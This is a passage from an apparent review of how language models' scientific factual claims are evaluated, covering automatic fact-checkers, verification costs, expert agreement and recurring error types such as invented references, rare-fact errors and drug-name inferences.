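An open version of FActScore checked the claims against the survey paper or encyclopedia article, and VeriScore checked them against web pages. CiteVal looked up the references in a publication database and combined the share that exist with whether the model gave enough references. All three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table gives each general model's average score, then the average for its fine-tuned version. The researchers ran VeriScore on only three pairs of models.

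| General model → fine-tuned model | FActScore | VeriScore | CiteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar-8B | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.63 | 0.40 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM1.5-7B | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.59 → 0.55 | 0.25 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM1.5-14B | 0.67 → 0.60 | – | 0.32 → 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base-8B | 0.67 → 0.61 | – | 0.27 → 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base-32B | 0.66 → 0.61 | – | 0.37 → 0.23 |
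| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu-7B | 0.63 → 0.63 | – | 0.06 → 0.01 |
| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu-70B | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.66 → 0.65 | 0.30 → 0.18 |

The table only partly supports Abu Ahmad and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuned models are less reliable across all types of hallucination. Citations got worse in every pair, though the drop for the SciTulu models came partly from giving fewer references rather than inventing more. FActScore fell in five pairs and barely moved in the other two, while VeriScore rose in one of three. The overall differences in these scores are small, and the pairs differ in training method as well as training text. Still, the results don't suggest that fine-tuning on science made the models' claims more accurate.

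The researchers also report that fine-tuned models sound more certain but have lower internal confidence, measured by the probabilities they assign to their own words. Internal confidence fell on average across the pairs, but it fell only in the four with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rose in all three larger ones.

A bigger concern is how accurate the scores are. Two annotators per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in it, judged 958 claims from two of the models. FActScore matched their verdicts 61% of the time. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.05. A single survey paper can't confirm every true statement about its subject, which may explain some of the disagreement. VeriScore did better, at 69% and 0.27, but the annotators had read the same search results that it used. Much of the evidence against fine-tuning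 therefore comes from a measure whose agreement with people was barely better than chance.

### Which claims need checking

The annotators also decided whether each claim was worth checking scientifically. They agreed on 77% of the claims, with a kappa of 0.29. Kappa was highest in the physical sciences and mathematics, at 0.43, and lowest in the humanities, at 0.17.

The two annotators agreed on clear cases. Both would check that micropores are less than 2 nanometres in size, but not that hospital staff are motivated to strive for excellence. They disagreed about the claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior antibacterial coatings for medical implants", which leaves out what the coatings are superior to. Other disputed claims were true under some conditions but stated as if they always held.

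These decisions change the score. Suppose a paragraph makes 20 claims, 14 of them supported, and four of the other six are too vague to check. Its precision is 70% if the evaluator keeps the vague claims and 87.5% if the evaluator drops them. Dropping them could even raise a vague model's score, since only its safest statements would count. An expert would need a few hours to write rules for each field, with examples of claims to keep and drop, and the rules would apply to every model tested.

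### What it costs to verify a claim

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* how much work it takes people to verify claims. They extracted 1,913 claims from models' answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Health was the most common topic, and others included taxes and company products.

Three professional annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, as of a stated date. They also marked each claim as a direct answer to the question, supplementary information or irrelevant. Only a quarter were direct answers. Each annotator spent about three minutes per claim, and the three verdicts on each claim cost about $7.50 in total.

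An average answer had 11 claims, so verifying one answer cost about $85. In the fine-tuning study, GPT-4o mini wrote 2,500 paragraphs with about 20 claims each. Verifying all those claims at the same cost per claim would cost over $380,000, whereas the web searches for all eight models that VeriScore graded cost about $400.

These annotators were not experts in the subjects and were given up to ten relevant web pages for each claim, so specialist claims would take more work to check. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used more than 400 hours of work by experts and in-house staff to check 944 claims from AI-written research reports. That is about 25 minutes per claim, including several rounds of review.

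Despite the high price, experts working alone correctly judged only 60.8% of the claims with known answers that the researchers had hidden among those they checked. Most of these test claims contained a planted error, so the figure mainly measures how often the experts caught one. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from increasingly capable models, the experts got 90.9% right. A second look alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, since no expert who was wrong at first ended up right when the model was also wrong.

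Niwa and colleagues tested six models as fact-checkers, using a score that gives the three verdicts equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The models scored from 0.44 to 0.60 without evidence and from 0.69 to 0.77 with the exact passage the annotators had used. When they had to find the evidence among several pages, they scored from 0.46 to 0.71. The best two, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored only slightly lower when they had to choose among pages than when they were given the right page in full.

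All six models were less accurate on claims that answered the question directly, by 4 to 12 points, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, 74.6%, but got 67.0% of the direct answers right. GPT-5.1 scored 74.1% overall and 70.7% on direct answers. Because the questions came from misinformation, the direct answers may have been unusually contentious, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary scientific questions.

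On the research reports, checkers that rely on search snippets did much worse than one that reads whole documents. With the same underlying model, SAFE was 56% accurate and VeriScore 53%, compared with 83% for Huang and colleagues' own checker. SAFE marked only 41% of the supported claims as supported, often because the evidence was spread across a paper and no snippet contained it. The document-based checker cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together cut this to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76%. Experts had revised the reference verdicts after reading this checker's output, so its lead may be somewhat inflated.

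### Correct verdicts with faulty reasoning

A checker can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested for this in *Beyond Verdicts* with 84 false health claims, each citing a real study but misrepresenting it. Expert reviewers had published explanations of what was wrong with each claim. The researchers asked three models for a verdict and an explanation, then broke each explanation into separate arguments, each linking the study's design and findings to a particular fallacy, such as generalising from too small a sample.

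An argument counted as matching the experts' if it identified the same fallacy on similar grounds. An argument that didn't match counted as valid only if it was faithful to the study, relevant to the claim and strong enough to justify the verdict. The first column of the table gives results when the models saw no study, and the other columns give results with a detailed prompt. The last two columns cover only explanations that came with a correct verdict.

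| Model | Correct verdicts, no study | Correct verdicts, full study | Arguments matching experts' | Arguments accepted in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 74.6% | 19.0% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 73.4% | 10.2% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 44.6% | 11.9% | 86.9% |

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised the fewest false claims when given the study, but the arguments behind its correct verdicts were accepted at least as often as the other models'. GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B had similar verdict scores, but GPT-5's arguments matched the experts' nearly twice as often. Between 13% and 20% of the arguments behind correct verdicts failed the test. The failed arguments were more often too weak to justify the verdict than unfaithful to the study.

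The first column gives reason to be cautious about the verdicts. All three models did better without the study than with it, perhaps because they remembered the published reviews or were suspicious of striking health claims. Every claim was false, so a checker that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%, and a fair test of verdicts would need true claims as well.

The acceptance rates are also uncertain. The three models themselves judged whether arguments were relevant and sufficient, and one researcher, who knew which model had written each argument, checked faithfulness. That researcher rechecked only the parts that had failed, which could raise the acceptance rates but not lower them. The differences between 80% and 87% are too small to rank the models. But the evidence still shows that an expert shouldn't approve an explanation merely because its verdict is right.

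### Where splitting helps and where it loses information

Splitting a long answer into claims saves expert time when an automatic checker can settle most of them and leave the rest to the expert. Suppose VeriScore accepts 80 of 100 claims, with the error rates found in Amatya and colleagues' audit. An expert who reads only the 20 rejected claims would find seven that are true, and would miss two or three false claims among the 80 accepted. But on Huang and colleagues' research reports, only 72% of the claims VeriScore accepted were right, partly because the researchers had planted errors. At that rate, the expert would miss about 22 false claims. The saving therefore depends on the error rate among accepted claims in the relevant field, which someone has to measure first.

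Disagreements are another way to direct the expert's attention. In Huang and colleagues' study, experts checked all 621 claims in the test set once, but had to read only 361, 247 and 182 in the next three rounds. Those three rounds together took about a third of the total expert time.

Splitting an answer into claims usually preserves its meaning. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims, of which one misstated the original answer and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Missing conditions are harder to notice. For example, an answer might correctly give two endpoints for the alkaloid pathway in *A. fumigatus*, each for different isolates. If the claims leave out the isolates, they contradict each other.

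Giving the checker the whole answer can make its judgments worse. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer to the prompt, the scores of all four open models fell sharply. One of them, LLM-jp-4, called 93% of the claims supported, up from 54%, apparently because it treated the rest of the answer as evidence. Huang and colleagues judge whole sentences in context rather than splitting them into claims, but then a single unsupported detail makes the entire sentence count as unsupported.

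Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. One training method that Amatya and colleagues tested shortened the model's biographies to less than one claim on average, and these had the highest precision. F1@K penalises such answers, but as *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out, a fixed target number can't show which facts are missing.

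Jafari and colleagues instead extract a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents, rank them by importance and count how many the answer covers. They conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. That was true of all six models on two of the three question sets, but three of the six had higher recall than precision on the third. An expert could write the list of essential facts about a compound once, including which organism produces it, and use the list to grade every model.

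Finally, splitting an answer into separate claims can lose the relations between them. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticizes yes-or-no checks because they can't express order or grouping. An answer might name every compound in the fumigaclavine pathway but put the steps in the wrong order. If the evaluator checks only claims of the form "*A. fumigatus* makes this compound", all of them are true and the answer gets a perfect score. For pathways, mechanisms and experimental procedures, an expert therefore still needs to read the whole answer, or the evaluator must add the order of the steps as a separate claim.

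## Errors that recur when models recall scientific facts

Since checking every claim in an answer takes so much work, it helps to know in advance which claims are most likely to be wrong. Several kinds of error recur, and the antibiotic study by Wysocka and colleagues contains early examples of most of them. Its models are long out of date, but larger studies have since tested which of these errors persist and, in a few cases, what causes them.

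### Wrong answers in the antibiotic study

BioGPT named *Aspergillus* in 45 of the 57 answers in which it named a fungus, and by the count in the paper's text only 11 of those 45 were right. Wysocka and colleagues attribute this bias to the training text, since PubMed has almost 60,000 references on *Aspergillus* and only about 6,000 on ergosterol, the most-cited compound in the test. But BioGPT-large was trained on the same 15 million abstracts and gave *Aspergillus* in only 20 of its 74 answers that named a fungus, and GPT-4 gave it in 21 of 77. Neither figure is excessive, because *Aspergillus* species are among the listed producers of three of the ten compounds. The number of papers on a fungus therefore doesn't fully explain the bias, and model size seems to matter too, perhaps because a small model has learned few other answers.

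Verrucarin A comes from *Albifimbria verrucaria*, a fungus that biologists used to call *Myrothecium verrucaria*. Each of the three Llama 2 models named *Verrucaria*, an unrelated genus, on four or five of the 11 prompts. The compound's name is a useful clue because it resembles the species part of the fungus's name, but the models turned it into a genus. GPT-3 made up organisms, such as "Streptomyces myriocin" for the compound myriocin. ChatGPT and GPT-4 named a correct fungus for verrucarin A on every prompt.

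Even the best models failed to recognise the compound conidiogenone and often wrote instead about conidiation, the process by which moulds form spores. A PubMed search finds nine results for conidiogenone and 6,047 for conidiation. The two words also look alike, so the study can't separate the effect of the term's rarity from that of the similar name.

ChatGPT named a correct fungus 49 times, but only 35 of those descriptions were fully correct. Most of the mistakes were in the year of discovery, the discoverer's name or the class of the compound. In one definition, ChatGPT called aphidicolin a diterpene but gave it a formula with 18 carbon atoms. Diterpenes are built on 20, so a chemist might notice the contradiction, but few lay readers would.

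Finally, answers changed with the wording of the prompt. BioGPT-large named, on at least one prompt, a correct fungus for nine of the ten compounds, but no single prompt worked for more than six. Adding "is a compound" or "is a substance" to the prompt raised BioGPT's correct definitions from 1 in 20 to 7 in 20, but only two of the seven were specific. In one of the vague ones, BioGPT wrote that flavasperone has "a wide range of pharmacological properties", which is true of many compounds.

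Rewording also affected later models. In *BioPulse-QA* (2026), rewording biomedical questions changed the scores of GPT-4o and three other models by between −0.085 and +0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 12 changes averaged less than +0.01, so the new wording was not harder overall, but it could still skew a single comparison between two models by several hundredths.

### Rare facts

Models are usually less accurate on rarer facts, and most of the evidence for this is correlational. Smith and colleagues fitted the scores of 16 models on scholarly references to the equation

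*quality* = σ(*α* log₁₀ *P* + *β* log₁₀ *S* + *γ*)

where *P* is the model's number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. They estimated *α* at 1.48 and *β* at 0.46. In this equation, a model ten times bigger does as well on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer works. Model size alone explained 42% of the variation in the scores, and topic size another 18%.

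Topic size and quality were positively correlated in 37 of the 38 models that Smith and colleagues tested, but the correlation in DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to zero (0.02). That model's large gap between climate change and rural school dropout, the two extremes of the range, isn't typical of the 24 topics.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar relationship in 100 references, where citation counts explained 56% of the variation in accuracy. But citation counts are only a proxy for how often the training text mentions a paper, which outsiders can't observe for most models. Highly cited papers also tend to be older and to belong to bigger fields, so the correlation doesn't show that infrequent mentions cause the errors.

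Experiments that control how often a fact appears in training provide better evidence. Gaber and colleagues mixed invented facts into training text, varied how often they appeared, and found that accuracy rose with repetition. This shows that repetition helps a model learn a fact, but any particular error in a commercial model may still have another cause.

Yi and colleagues partly tested this with their biomedical triples, using ROME, a method that changes parameters in one layer of a model, to write facts into BioMedLM. ROME made models reproduce the inserted statements about 98% of the time, whether the facts were rare or common. But BioMedLM's accuracy was still 16% lower, in relative terms, on questions about the rarest facts than on questions about the most common ones, compared with 23% lower before the edits. If missing statements had been the only problem, the gap should have almost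 disappeared. Yi and colleagues point to questions with several correct answers as an explanation for the remaining gap. The model may also have stored too little about the rare entities to use the new facts in other contexts, which would fit WikiProfile's finding that leading models often store rare facts but fail to recall them.

*LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) compared facts about the same drug, so a drug's fame could not explain the difference. For each of 574 drugs, it used three conditions that the drug treats (*indications*) and three that make it dangerous to take (*contraindications*), all from a biomedical database. Wikipedia and a sample of PubMed abstracts together mentioned 29% of the indications but only 16% of the contraindications.

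The researchers then tested five versions of Qwen2.5, an open model, on such facts using five-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% in the smallest version (0.5 billion parameters) to 49.8% in the largest (14 billion). Accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27% at every size, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

The number of mentions can't fully explain this gap, because even among the facts that Wikipedia names, the largest version got 84% of the indications right but only 40% of the contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles state a drug's uses at the start and put its warnings in long lists. The answer key may also contribute, since the database often names a narrow subtype, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, where ordinary texts name only the disease. The study tested only small models, with at most 14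 billion parameters, so the gap could be narrower in leading models.

When the researchers supplied a passage that named the condition, accuracy rose by 14 points on contraindications and 11 on indications. The models could therefore use a written warning at least as well as a written benefit. This suggests that they had not learned the warnings or could not recall them, rather than that they struggled with questions about risk.

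### Names that mislead

Models make an error similar to the verrucarin A one in pharmacology, where the ending of a drug's name often indicates its class. Names ending in "-cillin", for example, belong to antibiotics. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attached real endings to invented stems and asked ten models about the resulting names. Many models treated "dimicillin", which doesn't exist, as an antibiotic. Names with invented endings misled them less often.

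To find out how much models rely on endings with real drugs, Mo and colleagues compared the probability of the correct definition for three versions of a name: the real one, one that keeps only the ending, and one that is entirely invented. The score for the ending is

(*p*<sub>ending</sub> − *p*<sub>invented</sub>) / (*p*<sub>real</sub> − *p*<sub>invented</sub>)

Suppose a model gives the correct definition of ampicillin a probability of 0.9 when it sees the real name, 0.7 when it sees "dimicillin", which keeps only the ending, and 0.1 when it sees a fully invented word. The ending then accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8 difference between the real name and the invented word, or 75%. Similar scores measure the effect of the stem alone and the effect of the full name beyond that of its parts.

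On multiple-choice questions about 653 real drugs, Qwen2.5-7B relied mainly on the ending of the drug's name for 206 and on the full name for 157. For another 250, the real name did not reliably help the model more than an invented one. Reliance on endings was stronger for drugs that appeared less often in the training text of OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.21).

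The models inferred a drug's class from the ending of its name. This inference is often right because the endings follow an official naming system, but it can lead to errors about details that differ within a class. OLMo-3-7B described the antihistamine antazoline with the mechanism of naphazoline, a different drug, and credited seliciclib with clinical trials of other drugs ending in "-ciclib". The models' explanations rarely revealed the inference. In 70 cases where a model relied on the ending of a real drug's name, the explanation mentioned the ending in only one to three cases, depending on the model.

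Mo and colleagues also have causal evidence that the ending of a drug's name affects the answers of two models with 7 billion parameters. They ran the models on fully invented names, then replaced one internal state at a time with the matching state from a run on a name with a real ending. This made the answer implied by the ending more probable, especially when they replaced states in the early and middle layers at the end of the drug's name.

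Newer and larger models still rely on the endings of drug names. The ten models tested included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and the larger models generally followed endings more than the small ones did on the multiple-choice questions. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more cautious about invented drugs but slightly worse at recognising real ones.

Models can also store a fact but fail to recall it when a question uses a different name for the same thing. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026), 13 models answered questions about the same facts under different names. Their answers rarely changed between "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". They changed much more with aliases and abbreviations, and initials such as "NYT" for *The New York Times* were especially difficult. Sometimes a model failed with the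 standard name but succeeded with an alias, so always using the standard name does not solve the problem.

Nishida and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy on an entity under one name often depended on how frequently the training text mentioned that entity under all its names combined, so models don't learn each name entirely separately. They tested older models on facts about people and other general subjects, but the same test would be easy to run in science. An evaluator could ask about *Aspergillus fumigatus* and *Neosartorya fumigata*, or give a compound's common name, its systematic name and its structure in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text.

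Differences between the brand and generic names of medicines cause similar problems. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) summarises earlier work by Gallifant and colleagues, which found that models perform worse when a medicine's name differs from the one used in the medical literature. Patients are more likely to know the brand name. The paper itself studies Chinese medicines and finds that models rely too heavily on a product's name to work out what it contains.

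### Identifiers and numbers

Models have almost no way to infer a database identifier from other knowledge. For example, the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary for the signs of disease, lists ataxia as HP:0001251, a number that can't be worked out from medical knowledge. In *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked two models from 2024 for the identifiers of 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 Gene Ontology (GO) terms for parts of cells. GPT-4o got 8.8% of the HPO identifiers and 17.8% of the GO identifiers right, and Llama 3.1 405B scored about the same.

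The models did better on GO than on HPO, which shows that familiarity with a term did not make up for rarely seeing its identifier. HPO terms appear about eight times as often as the GO terms in PubMed Central, a collection of full-text papers, but HPO identifiers appear only about once each on average, compared with ten times for the GO identifiers. The models found the right identifier for fewer than 1% of the terms that curators had never used to describe a disease or a protein.

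Hier and colleagues also found that models did better on HPO identifiers that begin with three zeros. They attribute this to the way models split numbers into fragments. But if HPO numbers roughly follow the order in which terms were added, these terms would also be the oldest and have had the most time to appear in papers. So this result is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the comparison between the vocabularies.

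An experiment with further training supports the distinction between arbitrary and meaningful names. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) trained models on three sets of pairs: HPO terms with their identifiers, GO terms with theirs, and gene symbols with protein names. Only the model trained on gene symbols improved on pairs it had not seen. A gene's symbol often resembles the name of its protein, while the HPO and GO identifiers are arbitrary codes that a model has to memorise one by one.

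Discovery years are nearly as arbitrary, which may be why ChatGPT got them wrong after naming the right fungus. Other numbers, such as melting points, can be partly predicted from related compounds. A numerical test should therefore set the permitted error in advance and compare the model's answers with a simple estimate, such as one based on related compounds.

### Superseded findings

A model can also repeat something that used to be correct. For the organism that produces verrucarin A, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the older name, *Myrothecium verrucaria*, which the study accepted along with the current one. The error is more serious when new research has overturned a finding. A larger model doesn't solve this, because it can't have stored a correction published after its training ended.

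In *ScienceMeter*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods update a model's scientific knowledge. They collected 15,444 papers from ten fields in groups of three: one from before the model's training ended, a newer one that cites it, and a later one that represents future knowledge. Another model wrote a true and a false claim for each paper. The researchers then updated two models with the second paper in each group, either by further training or by putting the paper in the prompt.

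A claim counted as known only if the model was both right and confident. On average, the best methods preserved 85.9% of the older claims the model had known and added 71.7% of the new claims it had not known. They also let the model anticipate 37.7% of the claims from the later papers. No method did best on all three measures.

Adding new knowledge sometimes made models worse at recalling older knowledge. In computer science, with the new paper in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B stated 84% of the new claims correctly but kept only 14% of the older ones. OLMo 2 32B, a larger model, kept 43%. Llama may have repeated the paper in the prompt when asked about a different one.

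Wang and colleagues found that preservation was lower in fields where recent papers had more citations, which they take as a sign that a field is changing rapidly. The correlation was strong (−0.71) but is based on only ten fields. The number of new claims the model acquired in a field was almost unrelated (0.05) to how often the field's specialised terms appeared in a large body of training text.

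ScienceMeter doesn't test retractions or reversals. It judges an old claim against the old paper, so a model that kept repeating a retracted finding would count as having preserved its knowledge. A test of superseded findings would count that as an error. It would use a list of claims that later work has overturned, and each question would state the date for which the answer should hold. The training text may contain many papers that repeat the original claim and few that mention the correction, so the most frequent version would sometimes be wrong.

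### Invented references

Requests for references make it easy to see what models produce when they lack a fact. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model Smith and colleagues tested, wrote 215 references, of which only 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references on political science were the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first authors' surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. The models filled gaps in a familiar pattern with common names, as BioGPT did with *Aspergillus*.

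Larger models invent fewer references but still get details wrong. The automatic checker fully verified 30% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 72% of those from the 405-billion-parameter one. Some of the remaining references were real papers with a wrong year, journal or co-author. The larger model also recalled more obscure work, with a median of 806 citations for its correct references, compared with 2,419 for the smaller model's.

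The problem persists in more recent models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81 out of 1, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85. These scores combine accuracy with relevance, so they don't show what share of the references exist. One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the checker. To limit the conflict of interest, the other four left out his ratings when they compared the checker with human ratings.

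The prompt probably increased the number of false references. It called for ten references on every topic, including one with just 32 scholarly works, and for no text besides the list. A model that could recall only four papers would have had to break these instructions to report the shortfall. Another prompt might produce fewer false references, but the experiment can't show how many fewer.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

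Models that lack a fact often guess instead of saying they don't know. In the antibiotic study, GPT-4 did something closer to admitting ignorance in 15 of 110 answers about fungi, where it asked for more context or called the question incomplete. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute the guessing to how models learn to predict text and how developers grade the results.

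A model can't work out arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model trained only to predict text will get wrong at least roughly the share of such facts that appear just once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong. This mathematical result about an idealised model connects errors on rare facts with errors on identifiers and dates.

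The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

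*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 30% sure would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing, so it should abstain.

The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher, as Rayeed and colleagues' results show. They used a harder set of contraindication questions, which ask who must avoid a drug, and included a "Not enough information" option. OLMo-2-7B got 33% right and 64% wrong. Granite-3.1-8B got 13% right, abstained on 67.5%, and got about 20% wrong. OLMo is more accurate, but it gave about three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, OLMo scores −31 per 100 questions and Granite −7.

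This fits the argument about incentives, but it doesn't prove that grading caused OLMo to guess, because the two models differ in many other ways. To test whether grading causes guessing, researchers could train copies of one model with different penalties for wrong answers, then test them on facts that none of the copies had seen.

Specialised training does not reliably prevent these errors either. In experiments by Mo and colleagues, Meditron3-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-7B, accepted invented drugs as real more readily than the general model did. Most of the models' answers that treated an invented drug as real expressed no doubt, so a confident tone does not justify skipping expert review of a claim.

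### Where expert checks matter most

A program can catch some of these errors without an expert. It can compare an identifier or a chemical formula with a database, and search for a reference by its title. Experts should see only the cases that the lookup can't settle, such as a real paper that may not support the claim attached to it.

Expert time is much better spent on claims about rare compounds with familiar-looking names. When such a claim is false, it is often true of a related compound, so it sounds right even to a reader with some training. An evaluator can look for these errors by asking the model the same question about an invented name with the same ending. If the model gives the same mechanism and trials for the invented drug, its answer about the real one probably came from the name. That answer may still be correct, but it is worth reviewing.

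Warnings and exceptions need checking even for well-known drugs, and official US drug labels are a good place to start. When the label named the condition, replacing a passage of ordinary prose with one from the label raised models' accuracy on contraindication questions from 40% to 56%. But the labels named only 23% of the contraindications in the database, and the section headed "Contraindications" named fewer than 3%. For those the labels don't name, a pharmacist has to judge whether the label omits a real danger, uses a broader term for the condition, or has no reason to mention it.

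In fast-moving fields, experts can also list the findings that recent work has overturned, because comparing models' answers won't reveal an error that all the models have learned. The list would need regular updates.

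## How far experts, lay reviewers and model graders agree

Experts don't always agree on whether an answer is right, which limits how closely lay reviewers or model graders can match them. Researchers measure agreement by having several graders mark the same answers, but this is only indirect evidence of accuracy, because graders can make the same mistake. In Huang and colleagues' study of AI-written research reports, experts working alone correctly judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims.

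### Agreement beyond chance

*Percentage agreement* is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but two graders who pass nearly everything will agree on most answers even if neither of them reads any. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each grader handed out verdicts at random, at their usual rates.

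Suppose two graders each pass 90 of 100 answers and agree on 90. By chance, they would both pass 81% of the answers (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. Kappa is this low because each grader rejects ten answers, but they both reject only five of the same ones. If each grader passed half of the answers instead, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. If each passed 95%, kappa would be −0.05, because the two would never reject the same answer.

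Percentage agreement therefore tends to rise as models improve, even if the graders get no better at spotting errors. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three models sorted grading criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones. They agreed 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so a version of kappa for more than two graders was only 0.43.

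Kappa can also be too low when nearly all the answers are correct. If two graders each reject 20 of 1,000 answers and agree on 970, kappa is only 0.23. Careful studies therefore report how many answers both graders passed, how many both failed, and how many they disagreed on. Several of the studies below use *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is similar to kappa but also works with more than two graders and with scores on a scale.

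### How well experts agree

In the HealthBench test, physicians judged whether models' answers to health questions met written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Most cases had only two graders, who judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so kappa works out at a little under 0.4.

Experts agreed more in *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, with a kappa of 0.59. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians made 82,500 matching decisions about Chinese medical answers, and their agreement was substantial but uneven. The difficult cases were often broadly plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug.

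In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), three physicians compared answers from different models on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness. They agreed least on factuality and most on conciseness. In one comparison of two models on factuality, agreement between single raters was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the formula, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, the physicians were choosing the more factual of two answers, not judging whether each was true, and that choice is close to arbitrary if both answers are accurate.

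The same physicians repeated the task two weeks later and changed about 17% of their labels. If each label is a choice between two verdicts, and physicians depart from their settled views at random, a 17% change implies that roughly 9% of the labels in each round were departures. A grader that always gave the physician's settled view would then match only about 91% of the recorded labels, so perfect agreement is not a realistic target.

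Averaging the marks of several experts makes them more reliable. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning in German law, the highest and lowest marks reviewers gave the same solution differed by 24 points on average, but the panel's average mark had a reliability of 0.84 out of 1.

### Why experts disagree

Missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement in HealthBench. A separate panel of physicians had labelled some of the prompts by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out information that could have been supplied, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. An evaluator can therefore remove some disagreement by writing clearer, more complete questions. For instance, isolates of *A. fumigatus* differ in where their alkaloid pathway ends, so two mycologists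 who have read different papers might disagree about an answer unless the question names the isolate.

But these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained. Criteria that called for a value judgement caused slightly more disagreement than factual ones, but this difference explained only about 1% of the variation. Strict and lenient graders also had little effect, since removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points.

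Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more within their own specialism, but the test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialism from the cases the physician had graded. Specialism probably matters more for long-tail facts, since most physicians can judge general health advice but few chemists know which fungi make festuclavine.

Some disagreement among experts is legitimate. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge how urgently patients need care, cites a growing literature against always reducing expert opinion to one correct label, because several judgements may be defensible. It separates the cases on which physicians agree from the ambiguous ones and scores models differently on the two groups.

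Fatigue could explain some of the labels that physicians changed in CLEVER, but so could borderline answers or second thoughts, and the study can't separate these causes. HealthBench has no data on such changes because no physician graded the same case twice. To measure fatigue, an evaluator could show an expert the same few answers early and late in a session, then compare how often the labels change with how often they change between two sessions when the expert is rested.

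### What scientists notice

Experts also look for different things. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied how scientists judged a system's answers to questions about their own papers. The researchers first worked with three experts to sort the errors in 68 answers into 20 kinds, then watched ten other scientists judge answers.

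One question was about the first tests of a microphone array. The expert saw that the answer put the tests in the wrong order and left out the main one. A model developer who read the same answer noted only that it lacked detail and important information.

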